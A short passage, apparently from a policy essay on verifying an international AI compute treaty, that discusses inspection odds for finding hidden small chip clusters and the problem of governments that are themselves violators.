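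In a wide treaty, each government could use electricity records to search its own territory for small clusters. Parshall estimates that if a run of 10²⁶ operations were split among about 130 sites with 16 chips each, those sites could be hidden among around 235,000 possible locations in the United States. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites within two years, if inspectors always recognised what they found. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

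That search works against private violators in a country whose government wants to catch them, but a government that is itself the violator controls the electricity records. Most members would then depend on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. Baker and colleagues think this would be reasonable because each power has its own reasons to catch the other. But either might withhold what it knew, as the United States did with Pakistan in 1978. A quota of visits that the inspectorate can use without a tip from either power would make the other members less dependent on them.
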